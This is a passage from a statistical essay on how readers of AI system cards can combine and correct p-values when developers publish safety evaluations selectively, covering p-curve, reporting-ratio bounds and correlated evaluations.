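Sood's theorem assumes a property he calls selective dominance, which is stronger than ordinary validity. It means that, after any selection, a null p-value is no more likely to be small than a uniform p-value that went through the same selection. Sood proves that this holds whenever the density of the null p-value is nondecreasing on [0, 1].

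Most common tests qualify. Two-sided tests of an exact null hypothesis do, because their p-values are uniform. So do F-tests in regression, suitably constructed permutation tests, and the standard one-sided tests for normal data. If the new model is less safe than the old one, one-sided p-values become steadily more common towards 1, so the correction is conservative. In the earlier example, where the model was worse by one standard error on every evaluation, about 1.7% of the published results would still be significant after the correction.

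Dividing p-values by the reporting cutoff can fail when they come from counts, because they can then take only certain values. Suppose two models differ on only seven prompts, and the p-value from an exact test is the probability that seven fair coin flips would favour the new model at least as strongly. The smallest possible p-value is 1/128, or 0.008, and the next is 0.0625, so a developer with a 0.05 cutoff would publish only p-values of 0.008. Dividing each by 0.05 gives 0.16, and five such results have a Fisher p-value of 0.046. Fisher's test on five published results would therefore always reject the global null at the 0.05 level, even when it was true.

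Sood avoids this by requiring a continuous p-value, which an analyst can construct from counts by adding a random amount. A simpler repair is to divide each reported p-value by the largest p-value below the cutoff that the test could have produced. In the example above, this is 0.008 itself, so each conditional p-value is 1. The problem shrinks as the counts grow. In the paired comparison of 200 requests, where the two models differed on 21, the possible p-values nearest the cutoff are 0.039 and 0.095. The exact p-value of 0.0036 should therefore be divided by 0.039, which gives 0.092. Dividing by 0.05 would give 0.072.

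Unpaired comparisons pose a further difficulty. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) point out in *P-curve* that the conditional p-value for a difference between two proportions depends on the unknown true proportions. The exact paired test avoids this problem because it considers only the requests on which the models differ.

### Using only the smallest p-values

Sood also gives two versions of Fisher's test that correct only a subset of the results. The truncated Fisher test, adapted from a 2002 proposal by Zaykin and colleagues, uses only p-values at or below a threshold τ that the analyst fixes in advance. The analyst divides each of these by τ and combines them with Fisher's test, counting two degrees of freedom for each p-value kept. The running example used this calculation with τ = 0.05.

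A stricter threshold can help even when no results are missing. Suppose a developer publishes all ten of its evaluations, with p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and seven of 0.95. Fisher's ordinary test gives a combined p-value of 0.092, because each of the seven poor results adds two degrees of freedom and almost nothing to the statistic. The truncated test with τ = 0.5 drops those seven, doubles the other three p-values and gives 0.0005. This is strong evidence that the model has improved on at least one of the three remaining evaluations, although it may have become worse on the other seven.

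The top-k test divides the k smallest p-values by the next smallest and combines them in the same way. It works because publishing the k best results is like publishing every result below a cutoff, with the next smallest p-value as the cutoff. In the example with ten evaluations, k = 3 gives a combined p-value of 0.0001. In Sood's simulations, both tests also did better than Fisher's ordinary test when three of ten effects were real and the other seven ran strongly the opposite way. Fisher's test did better when all ten effects were real.

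An outsider can seldom use the top-k test, because it needs a p-value that a selective developer has not published. If the five results in the running example were the developer's best five, the conclusion would depend on the sixth p-value. A sixth p-value of 0.50 would turn each 0.01 into 0.02, and Fisher's combined p-value would be about 2 in 100,000. The five would not be jointly significant if the sixth were below about 0.062, and if it were 0.011, the combined p-value would be almost 1.

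A developer could solve this by also publishing the sixth-smallest p-value, without disclosing the other unreported results. But the test also requires the analyst to fix k before seeing the results. If a developer decided to publish five p-values because there was a large gap after the fifth, the combined p-value would be too small.

### Originals and replications in psychology

Sood tried the 0.05 correction on 92 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration had repeated. All 92 original studies had p-values of 0.05 or less; Sood excluded seven others that did not. The replications were not chosen for their results, so their p-values need no correction. For each pair, Sood divided the original p-value by 0.05 and combined the result with the replication's p-value using Fisher's test.

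For instance, an original p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.20. Combining this with a replication p-value of 0.04 gives 0.047, which is just significant, while a replication p-value of 0.10 gives 0.098.

| Evidence used | Significant out of 92 |
|---|---|
| Replication alone | 34 |
| Corrected original alone | 39 |
| Both combined | 47 |

If none of the 92 effects were real and the correction were valid, each row would contain four or five significant results by chance. The corrected original results therefore seem to contain real evidence, which readers would lose by ignoring the original studies.

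Sood is surprised that the original studies, after correction, produced more significant results than the replications, and offers several explanations. The difference may be due to chance, or the originals and replications may have differed in their participants, equipment or sample sizes. Some of the replicators may have wanted the studies to fail. Or the selection of the originals may have been stricter than the correction allows for, in which case the figures of 39 and 47 would both be too high, since both depend on the corrected p-values. The reanalysis cannot test the method's assumption, so it shows only how much evidence the method can recover if that assumption is right.

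### P-curve and p-uniform

Psychologists had been using this correction, under the name p-curve, for a decade before Sood's paper. Simonsohn and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant findings. The p-curve is the distribution of the p-values below 0.05. If none of the effects are real and researchers only hide their nonsignificant results, the curve should be flat. If at least some effects are real, p-values near 0.01 should be more common than p-values near 0.04.

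To test for this, an analyst discards every p-value above 0.05, divides the rest by 0.05, and combines them. In 2014 Simonsohn and colleagues combined them with Fisher's test, which made p-curve the same as a truncated Fisher test with τ = 0.05. In 2015 they switched to Stouffer's test because a few extreme results affect it less. They also added a "half" p-curve, which uses only p-values below 0.025 and divides them by 0.025, in case researchers had aimed for a threshold stricter than 0.05. Under their 2015 rule, a set of studies has "evidential value" if the half p-curve is significant at the 5% level, or if both the half and full p-curves are significant at the 10% level. The running example fails this rule because its Stouffer p-value is 0.030 for the full p-curve but 0.29 for the half.

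*Meta-analysis using effect size distributions of only statistically significant studies* (van Assen, van Aert and Wicherts, 2015) presents p-uniform, a related method that also estimates the size of the effect and tests for publication bias. For each possible effect size, p-uniform calculates the probability that each significant study would get a result at least as extreme as the one it got, given that the result was significant. The estimate is the effect size at which these conditional p-values look uniformly distributed.

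Van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values*, applied p-curve and p-uniform to 25 studies of whether holding something heavy makes people judge things as more important. A standard meta-analysis found a medium-to-large effect, with a z-score of 10.9. But 23 of the studies were significant, and their p-values averaged 0.028, slightly above the 0.025 expected of significant results if there were no effect. The corrected p-values were 0.85 with p-curve and 0.83 with p-uniform. Brilhante and colleagues, who estimated the cutoff for the same 25 p-values instead of assuming it, likewise found that selection could have produced the whole set.

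These methods' effect size estimates are less reliable than their tests. Van Aert and colleagues give the example of a field in which half the effects are 0 and half are 1, and every study is very large. All the studies of real effects are significant, compared with 5% of the others, so p-curve estimates an average effect of 0.95 instead of 0.5. A reader who applied p-curve to a developer's significant results would learn, at best, the average improvement on the evaluations that produced them.

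### The 2025 dispute over p-curve

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend that researchers stop using the p-curve tests. Of the 270 published p-curve analyses they reviewed, 84% reported a significant result for evidential value. As with any combination test, such a result means only that at least one effect in the set is not zero, though many users treat it as certifying the quality of a whole literature.

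Their statistical objections mostly concern the switch to Stouffer's test. For three studies with z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, the Stouffer version of p-curve gives a combined p-value of 0.048. Rounding the last z-score to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198. The rounding barely changes that study's two-sided p-value, but brings it so close to 0.05 that the conditional p-value rises from 0.991 to 0.9999. Stouffer's test converts these conditional p-values to z-scores of about −2.3 and −3.8. Fisher's test gives 0.0012 in both cases, because a conditional p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to its statistic.

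Morey and Davis-Stober trace this sensitivity to the Stouffer version being inadmissible, which means that some other test has at least as much power against every alternative and more against at least one. For z-scores and similar statistics, a test that combines results is admissible only if the set of results for which it fails to reject is convex, meaning that any point midway between two members of the set also belongs to it. The Stouffer version's set is not convex. With two studies, it fails to reject if one z-score is enormous and the other is close enough to the cutoff, and also if the two scores are swapped, but it rejects at the midpoint between these results, where both z-scores are large. The Fisher version is admissible for z-scores.

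Stouffer's test is the most powerful choice for equal improvements when every result is available, but not after selection. Selection changes the shape of the null distribution, so Stouffer's conversion no longer recovers the original z-scores. For five selected results with the same true improvement, the most powerful test adds up the original z-scores and compares the total with what selected null results would give. In the running example, this gives a p-value of about 0.07, between Stouffer's 0.030 and Fisher's 0.097.

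The remaining objection to p-curve is that stronger evidence can weaken the conclusion (non-monotonicity). If we add a sixth evaluation with a p-value of 0.051 to the running example, p-curve discards it and the combined Stouffer p-value stays at 0.030. If its p-value is 0.049 instead, p-curve includes it and the combined p-value rises to 0.19. The half p-curve makes this worse by adding a second boundary at 0.025.

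Part of this behaviour is reasonable. If a developer publishes everything below 0.05, a published p-value of 0.049 is more likely when there is no improvement than when there is one, so it should count against the claim of improvement. The inconsistency comes from ignoring the p-value of 0.051, and any method that discards results above a cutoff will have the same problem.

Simonsohn (2025) accepts in *P-curve works in practice* that p-curve can have all these properties but argues that they rarely matter. He compares the critics' examples to testing cars by dropping pianos on them. One of those examples combines six studies that have extremely small p-values with a seventh whose p-value is 0.0499997.

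To check for non-monotonicity, he simulated sets of about ten significant studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001. The p-curve result weakened in 0.2% to 2.8% of the simulations. This is good evidence that lowering all the p-values slightly seldom weakens the result. The simulations are less informative about Morey and Davis-Stober's case, in which one p-value crosses a boundary while the others stay the same.

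Simonsohn tested p-curve's sensitivity to results near the cutoff by adding a study with a p-value of 0.04988 to sets of ten. Its power fell by between 0.1% and 5%. He also notes that a study with 35% power has only about a one in 2,500 chance of a p-value so close to 0.05, and that the p-curve app shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme values. These are fair points for sets of ten or more, but smaller sets are more fragile, and a p-value can matter without being so close to the cutoff. In the example above, one p-value of 0.049 was enough to overturn five results of 0.01, and about one in 130 published results would fall between 0.049 and 0.05 if each evaluation had 50% power.

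Simonsohn defends Stouffer's test by arguing that one tiny p-value may come from an error or fraud, so several moderately small ones are more credible. One of his illustrations is the running example, with five p-values of 0.01. In another, one p-value is 0.000001 and four are 0.045. Stouffer's test gives a combined p-value of 0.68, and Fisher's gives 0.012. He reports that switching to Stouffer's test lost at most 2% of power in the original paper's simulations. Morey and Davis-Stober show much larger losses when one study has a large effect and the rest have none.

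The proofs show that the Stouffer version wastes information and can behave absurdly, but the simulations show that it seldom does so in sets of ten or more similar studies. Neither result affects validity, since both versions have a false positive rate of 5% if every significant result is equally likely to be published. Even so, Fisher's test seems the better choice for a handful of safety evaluations, where a single result near the cutoff could decide the outcome. It is also the only p-curve test that Morey and Davis-Stober do not rule out, although they suggest avoiding it too until statisticians better understand how it behaves with t-tests and with mixtures of different tests.

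The two sides also disagree about the app's estimate of average power. Morey and Davis-Stober constructed a case in which the true average was 66% but the estimate settled at 87%, and adding studies did not correct it. Simonsohn replies that the estimate was off by about one percentage point in his own simulations, where power varied widely, and attributes the larger errors to a few studies with extremely high power. Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025), by the developer of a rival method, z-curve, argues that both sides chose simulations that suited them. It also reports that p-curve estimated an average power of 91% for the original studies in the Open Science Collaboration's project, but fewer than 40% of the replications succeeded.

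The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with the critics about the mathematics. In *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* (2025), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling named after their paper, he says he would not trust a hypothesis test or estimate from any of these methods. He values p-curve as a way to picture how selection changes a set of p-values, but thinks the real solution is to go back to the original, unselected data. For system cards, that would mean asking developers for the missing results.

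### When the assumed rule is wrong

Dividing by 0.05 gives a valid test only if 0.05 is no higher than the developer's real cutoff. Suppose the developer publishes only results with p-values of 0.01 or less, and a reader divides those p-values by 0.05. Every conditional p-value is then 0.20 or less. With five published results and no real improvement, Stouffer's test rejects the global null every time, and Fisher's does so 99% of the time.

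A reader can easily divide by the wrong cutoff. Suppose a developer calls a result significant when its two-sided p-value is below 0.05, and publishes only the significant improvements. The one-sided cutoff is then 0.025. If the reader divides the one-sided p-values by 0.05 instead of 0.025, the false positive rate for five results is 33% with Fisher's test and 56% with Stouffer's.

Readers cannot determine the cutoff from the published p-values. If the cutoff was 0.05 and the new model is no safer, all five p-values would be 0.01 or less only about once in 3,100 sets. Such a set could occur because the new model is safer or because the developer's cutoff was 0.01.

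A reader who assumes too low a cutoff still has a valid test, with somewhat less power. For example, if the real cutoff is 0.10, the reader can discard all p-values above 0.05 and divide the rest by 0.05. A cautious reader could therefore assume a low cutoff, but in the running example, even assuming 0.025 gives no significant result.

The 0.05 correction also assumes that published null p-values are uniform below 0.05, which depends on how the developer reached a significant result. In the model that Simonsohn and colleagues use, a researcher who gets a p-value above 0.05 either tries again with new data or adjusts the analysis, and stops at the first significant result. Trying again with new data keeps the published null p-values uniform below 0.05. Small adjustments to the analysis of the same data tend to produce p-values just under 0.05, because each attempt resembles the failed one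 before it. Sood uses this second pattern to argue that his rule of thumb also protects against such adjustments, since they make the conditional p-values too large, if anything.

A developer that keeps testing after a significant result and reports the smallest of m p-values produces the opposite pattern. Under the null, the published p-values are concentrated towards zero, so dividing them by 0.05 undercorrects. Van Aert and colleagues warn that such practices can bias p-curve and p-uniform in either direction, depending on what the researchers did.

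The size of this error depends on the number of attempts. For independent attempts, the table gives the false positive rate that remains after a reader discards p-values above 0.05 and multiplies the rest by 20.

| Attempts per evaluation | One published result | Five results, Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.5% | about 6% |
| 20 | 8% | about 12% |
| 100 | 22% | about 70% |

The correction is nearly right for a few attempts, because the smallest of five null p-values is almost uniform between 0 and 0.05. It fails when a developer can easily run an evaluation dozens of times and report only the smallest p-value.

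Sood's theorem can handle repeated attempts if the reader knows the number of attempts, m, and the developer publishes the best attempt for every evaluation. The null p-values then follow the Beta(1, m) distribution, and the conditional p-value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With five attempts at each evaluation, every 0.01 in the running example becomes 0.049, and Fisher's combined p-value is 0.0008. For the same five published p-values, the combined p-value was 0.097 under a 0.05 cutoff and 1 under a 0.01 cutoff, so a reader needs to know which rule the developer followed to correct them.

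## What can be said when the reporting rule is unknown

Suppose a reader knows that the developer published every result below some cutoff, but not where the cutoff was. No version of Fisher's or Stouffer's test is then valid. Both tests treat smaller p-values as stronger evidence, so a test that rejects the global null for five p-values of 0.01 must also reject it for any five p-values below 0.01. If the developer's cutoff was 0.01, readers only ever see sets like that, and the test rejects every time, even when the new model is no safer than the old one. The same argument works for any other set of p-values, by putting the cutoff at the smallest one. A test of this kind therefore either never rejects or has a false positive rate of 100% for some cutoff, and testing at a stricter level than 5% doesn't help. (A reader who knew the total number of evaluations could still use the Fisher bound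 for a known N, which holds under any rule.)

This argument does not apply to tests that only compare the published p-values with each other, because changing the cutoff multiplies all the null p-values by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged. Sood's top-k test is one example, if the divisor is the largest published p-value. For p-values of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.04, it gives a combined p-value of 0.0003 whatever the cutoff was. But it gives 1 for the running example, because the five p-values are equal and their ratios are all 1. It also assumes that every result below the cutoff had the same chance of publication.

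Even these tests fail if the developer could have followed any reporting rule at all, because some rules make null p-values look like those from a real improvement. Suppose one developer improves its model by one standard error on every evaluation and publishes everything. Another developer's model is no safer, but it publishes a p-value of 0.01 ten times as often as one of 0.5, and one of 0.5 ten times as often as one of 0.99, with the rate changing smoothly in between. The two sets of published p-values have almost the same distribution, so no test can detect the first developer's improvement much more often than it falsely indicates one for the second.

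### A limit on the reporting ratio

The reader therefore has to assume something about the reporting rule, but can assume much less than its exact form. One option is to assume a limit on the reporting ratio η. The correction below follows from Sood's formula for a known selection function.

The probability that a reported null p-value is at most t is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du / (∫₀ᵗ s(u) du + ∫ₜ¹ s(u) du).

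This fraction is largest when the developer reports every p-value up to t at the highest rate and everything above t at the lowest. The highest rate is η times the lowest, so F(t) is at most ηt / (ηt + 1 − t). Putting the observed p-value in place of t gives the corrected value

q = ηp / (1 + (η − 1)p).

In terms of odds, q/(1 − q) = η × p/(1 − p), so selection can multiply the odds of a null p-value this small by at most η. The corrected value q is never smaller than the true conditional p-value, so it is valid for every selection function with a ratio of η or less. Fisher's and Stouffer's tests can combine the corrected values if the evaluations are independent and the developer decides separately whether to report each one.

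Bayesian statistics has an equivalent formula. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) gives an event's highest possible probability when a density is known only to lie between a lower and an upper function before it is scaled to integrate to 1. If those functions are 1 and η, and the event is a p-value of at most p, the result is q.

For the running example, the correction gives these values.

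| Highest ratio allowed (η) | Each 0.01 becomes | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.4 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 0.020 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.0015 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.051 |

The combined finding stays significant up to a ratio of about 19 with Fisher's test and 30 with Stouffer's. Weaker findings lose significance at much lower ratios. For example, the p-values 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 are jointly significant only up to about 1.2 with Fisher's test and 1.7 with Stouffer's.

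A ratio of 19 means that a developer that always publishes its most welcome results also publishes at least one in 19 of its least welcome ones. If it never publishes some kind of result, the ratio is infinite. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much is missing. A developer that withheld only p-values above 0.99 would have an infinite ratio, even though it hid only 1% of its null results and barely changed the distribution of the rest. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) builds on an alternative approach, which assumes that the published share of studies is known and bounds the bias in the average effect.

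Reporting the best of several attempts also has an infinite ratio, because a p-value near 1 almost never gets reported. For small p-values, though, m attempts have about the same effect as a ratio of m. A reported p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.049 after correcting for five attempts, and 0.048 after correcting for a ratio of five.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows the reporting rate to jump exactly at the observed p-value. A reader who knew that the developer published all results with p-values up to 0.05 and a tenth of the others would get a Fisher p-value of 0.003, while one who knew only that the ratio was at most ten would get 0.008. The gap widens at higher ratios.

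### Estimating the ratio

Whether a ratio of 19 or 30 is reassuring depends on how selective developers are. Researchers in other fields have estimated the ratio from published results, usually with a selection model of the kind that the statistician Larry Hedges proposed in 1992. The model assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution across studies, and that the chance of publication is constant within each of a few ranges of p-values, such as above and below 0.05. The analyst then picks the average effect, spread and reporting ratio that make the published results most probable.

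Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, warn that selection models often give unstable estimates in meta-analyses of ordinary size and may need considerably more than ten studies. If the only data are five significant results, the best-fitting ratio of the reporting probability for significant results to that for non-significant ones is always infinite. This is because hiding non-significant results makes it more likely that all five published results are significant, whatever the true effect. A developer that ran five evaluations with 80% power and hid nothing would get this estimate about a third of the time.

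Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, found two ways to estimate the ratio without assuming that true effects are normally distributed, one of which uses replications. Suppose an outsider repeats every published evaluation on the same number of fresh prompts. If the developer published everything, the original and the repeat are interchangeable, so a significant original with a non-significant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is 30 times as common as the second, significant results were 30 times as likely to be published.

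Their other method compares studies of different sizes. Without selective reporting, estimates from small studies should be distributed like those from large ones, but with more noise. Departures from this pattern reveal the reporting probabilities. The method works only if a study's size is unrelated to its true effect. This assumption could fail for safety evaluations if, for example, a developer writes more prompts for the risks it has worked hardest to reduce.

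Both methods give only the ratios between reporting probabilities. Halving every reporting probability would leave the distribution of published results unchanged, so neither method can show how many results are missing.

Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. They estimated a ratio of about three for studies of whether minimum wages reduce employment. In studies of mass deworming, significant results seemed less likely to be published than non-significant ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude the possibility that publication didn't depend on significance.

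Other estimates range even more widely. *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (Cao, Yi and Habiger, 2026) discusses a model that implies a ratio of 167, which Johnson and colleagues fitted to psychology replications. Mathur and VanderWeele surveyed 63 meta-analyses of at least 40 studies each and estimated that significant results in the expected direction were only 1.20 times as likely to be published as other results (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.53). Replication projects target the headline findings of journal articles, while meta-analyses also collect secondary results, which probably explains part of the difference.

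With a ratio of 3 or less, the running example is highly significant by either test. With a ratio of 30, neither test quite reaches significance, and with a ratio of 167, the combined p-values are 0.91 for Fisher's test and 0.77 for Stouffer's. But these last two figures allow the jump in reporting to come at 0.01. If the reader knew that it came at 0.05, a ratio of 167 would give 0.07 for Fisher's test and 0.02 for Stouffer's, so knowing where the jump is can matter more than knowing how big it is.

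Small details of the assumed reporting rule can also change the answer. Cao and colleagues describe a dispute over p-values from medical journal abstracts. An analysis that assumed every p-value below 0.05 was published estimated that 14% of the significant findings were false. Including p-values of exactly 0.05 raised the estimate to 20%. They also point out that a p-value of 0.051 is 167 times as likely to be published as one of 0.053 in the model with a ratio of 167, which is hard to believe for any real journal.

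When the reporting rule is unknown, analysts can fit several models and average their results. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (2024) did this for over 68,000 meta-analyses. The median effect fell from 0.24 to 0.13 standard deviations in medicine and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. Averaging protects against choosing the wrong one of these models, but the result can still be biased if none of them resembles the actual reporting rule.

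### Results that the developer had no reason to publish

Mathur and VanderWeele propose asking how large the ratio would have to be to explain the finding away, rather than estimating it. They call a result affirmative if it is significant and in the favoured direction, and assume that affirmative results are η times as likely to be published as all others. To correct for this, an analyst gives each non-affirmative result η times its usual weight.

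Suppose a developer publishes ten equally large evaluations. Harmful answers fall by a statistically significant 6.5 percentage points on five of them and rise by a nonsignificant average of 0.5 points on the other five. The average improvement is 3 points. Weighting the second five 13 times as heavily brings it to zero, so a ratio of 13 would account for the whole improvement. If the second five had instead improved by 1 point on average, no ratio could account for it, because the corrected average never falls below 1 point.

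Assuming an infinite ratio means discarding the affirmative results and analysing the rest. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, did this with 99 trials that compared atraumatic needles (which have a blunter tip) with conventional ones for lumbar punctures. Across all the trials, atraumatic needles appeared to halve the risk of headache. The 68 non-affirmative trials alone still showed a 29% reduction (confidence interval 21% to 36%), so favouritism towards significant results cannot account for the whole effect. In a meta-analysis of cancer drugs, removing the affirmative results changed an 18% reduction in the hazard of progression or death to a 3% increase. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applied the same procedure to 13 meta-analyses,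 and the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations.

The same idea applies to p-values if the developer publishes non-significant results at a constant rate, even a very low one. The published null p-values above 0.05 are then uniform between 0.05 and 1, so the reader can discard everything at or below 0.05, replace each remaining p with (p − 0.05)/0.95, and combine the results. For the five small evaluations with p-values of about 0.16, the combined p-value is 0.004 with Stouffer's test and 0.02 with Fisher's, compared with 0.014 and 0.053 without the correction. The corrected values are lower because 0.16 is closer to the bottom of the range when the range starts at 0.05 instead of 0. Published non-significant results can therefore be good evidence of improvement, and preferential publication of significant results cannot have produced that evidence.

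This method fails if the developer prefers to report near-misses over clearly bad results, for example by publishing whatever favours the new model. Mathur reports that, in simulations of more than 80 scenarios, analysing only the non-affirmative studies was robust to many such departures from its assumptions. The alternatives, including two-step selection models and model averaging, often did much worse when researchers had also adjusted their analyses to reach significance. However, simulations cannot cover every reporting rule, and the method cannot be used for the running example, which has no non-significant results.

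### Selective reporting that looks honest

A reader might check for signs of selection before trying to correct for it. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) derives how p-values must be distributed if researchers report honestly, whatever the true effects. For most common tests, the density must fall smoothly as p goes from 0 to 1, so a hump or jump near 0.05 is suspicious. But the density also falls smoothly when researchers report only the smallest of several independent p-values. For tests based on normal data, the paper therefore adds an upper limit on the density, which this practice can violate.

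The running example would fail this check. Sampling error gives unselected z-scores a variance of at least 1, so they should not all be equal. Whatever the true effects, five unselected p-values would all round to 0.01 in at most about one set in 9,000. If the developer published only results of 0.01 or less and the new model was no safer, all five would round to 0.01 in about one set in 32. The example uses equal p-values only to keep the arithmetic simple, but a reader who found such a set in a real system card would have good reason to suspect selection.

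Passing such a check is much less informative. Faridani's *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2026) proves that some selective reporting produces exactly the same distribution of results as honest reporting of different true effects. Suppose that true effects, measured in standard errors, follow a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative. A publisher reports each result with probability equal to the posterior probability that its true effect is positive. It therefore reports about 95% of results with a one-sided p-value of 0.01, half of those with 0.5 and 5% of those with 0.99. The published results then have the same distribution as the complete results of a field in which every true effect is positive, even though a third of the published results come from negative effects.

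A developer could follow this rule without unusual cunning, by publishing results according to how likely the improvement seemed to be real. Reporting the larger of two test statistics can be just as hard to detect if the true effects vary enough. So can understating the standard error in two-sided tests. If every true effect is zero and researchers report half the correct standard error, 33% of the results will be significant, and they will look like honest findings about a mixture of large and small effects. In AI evaluations, standard errors that ignore clusters of related prompts can be about half the correct size.

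Therefore, no analysis of the test statistics alone can put an upper limit on how much selective reporting has exaggerated the effects unless it assumes something about the form of selection. Some reporting rules can always be detected with enough data. For example, if researchers try again only after a non-significant result, the distribution of reported test statistics jumps at the significance threshold. But Faridani also shows that if true effects vary over a continuous range, no valid test can reliably detect selection that affects a share of results on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results. This share is about 14% for 50 results and 45% for five. The theorem concerns large samples, so these figures indicate only the scale of the problem.

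Faridani's simulations show how much data it takes in practice to detect selective reporting. He repeatedly drew samples of 1,500 real medical trials from a database and simulated selective reporting in some, either by always choosing the most significant outcome or by switching outcomes when the main one was not significant. Of the eight tests he compared, only his new one had meaningful power without too many false alarms. Applied to real data, it detected distortions in a set of 19,155 test statistics from 641 economics articles, but not in a set of 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 medical trials.

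### Sets of five to fifty results

A reader of system cards will have far fewer results than that. Even replications would not give a precise estimate of the ratio. Suppose a developer publishes 50 evaluations, each with 50% power, and its reporting ratio is 10. If an outsider repeats all 50, about 23 significant results will fail to replicate and about two non-significant ones will become significant. The estimated ratio is 23/2, or 11.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 100. The running example would be highly significant at one end of this interval and not at all significant at the other. The outsider would do better to combine the p-values from the repeats, because nobody selected which of those to report.

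Without replications, the limit on the ratio is the most practical of these methods, because it works for any number of results and doesn't require any non-significant ones. It reduces power moderately. If a developer ran five evaluations with 80% power each and published all the results, a reader who allowed for a ratio of 10 would still detect the improvement about 92% of the time with Stouffer's test. Allowing for a ratio of 30 would reduce this to about 67%.

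Stronger individual results help much more than additional results of the same strength. Fifty p-values of 0.01 can withstand a ratio of 40 with Fisher's test and 68 with Stouffer's, about twice as much as five can. Adding more cannot raise these ratios above 58 with Fisher's test or 99 with Stouffer's, where the limit is 99 because that ratio turns every p-value of 0.01 into 0.5. Five p-values of 0.001, however, can withstand a ratio of about 190 with Fisher's test and 300 with Stouffer's. A developer that wanted to convince sceptical readers would therefore gain more from a few large evaluations than from many small ones.

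## Evaluations that are not independent

Nearly every correction so far assumes that the evaluations are independent (the Bonferroni correction is an exception). This means that the errors in their scores must be independent, where the error is the gap between the rate that testers observe and the model's true rate on prompts of that kind. Five evaluations of one model can meet this assumption even though a model that does well on one safety test will probably do well on the next. Two evaluations are dependent if the same chance event affects both errors.

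For a fixed model, testers can easily make the sampling errors independent by drawing separate prompts for each evaluation and sampling each answer separately. The model's strengths and weaknesses carry over from one evaluation to the next, but they affect the true rates and don't make the errors dependent.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, asked small language models the same benchmark questions 30 to 100 times. When each answer had its own random seed, none of the 12 runs showed a detectable correlation between questions, although the test could have missed small clusters. Correlations appeared when all the questions in a pass through the benchmark shared a seed or a set of worked examples. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) queried eight model-based classifiers 100 times each on 20 safety prompts. The classifiers' answers were independent on any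 given prompt but correlated across prompts, because the same prompts tended to be hard for different classifiers.

### Where shared luck comes from

Shared prompts are one source of dependence between evaluations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the error in a score into data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from variation in a model's answers to the same question. If a developer compares two models twice on the same prompts, with fresh answers each time, the two results share their data noise but not their prediction noise. On a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that the standard error from data noise was usually less than half of that from prediction noise. In those cases, data noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance, so two such comparisons would have a correlation below 0.2. Reusing the answers as well raises the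 correlation. If two evaluations of 200 prompts each have 100 prompts and their answers in common, it is about 0.5.

A shared baseline run has a similar effect. Suppose a developer runs the old model once and compares that score with five separate scores for the new model. If the old model happened to score low in that run, all five comparisons will favour the new one. When the scores are independent and equally precise, half the variance of each difference comes from the baseline, so the differences have a correlation of 0.5. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* describes this problem in cancer research, where two analyses used the same normal breast tissue as a control, which inflated Fisher's statistic.

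Developers often use one language model to grade the answers in many evaluations. If that grader consistently favors one model, it biases every comparison in the same direction, whereas random grading mistakes only add noise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that applying the same correction for grader mistakes to both models being compared can reverse the sign of the difference between them. Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine model graders had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders.

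The last source of dependence matters only for some claims. Suppose the developer claims that a new training method makes models safer, but has trained only one model with it. A second training run would have produced a slightly different model, so the luck of the first run affects every evaluation. If this luck typically moves the rate of harmful answers by 1.4 percentage points, and each comparison has a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the 200-request example, the correlation between evaluations is 0.2. If the developer made a claim about only this particular model, the same evaluations could be independent.

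### The effect on the false positive rate

Stouffer's test divides the sum of k z-scores by √k because that is the sum's standard deviation when the z-scores are independent. If their average pairwise correlation is ρ, the combined Z has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)ρ instead of 1. For ten z-scores with an average correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 1.67. The usual threshold of 1.645 is then 0.98 standard deviations above zero, so the false positive rate is 16% instead of 5%.

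| Correlation | 5 results | 10 results | 20 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 24% | 31% |

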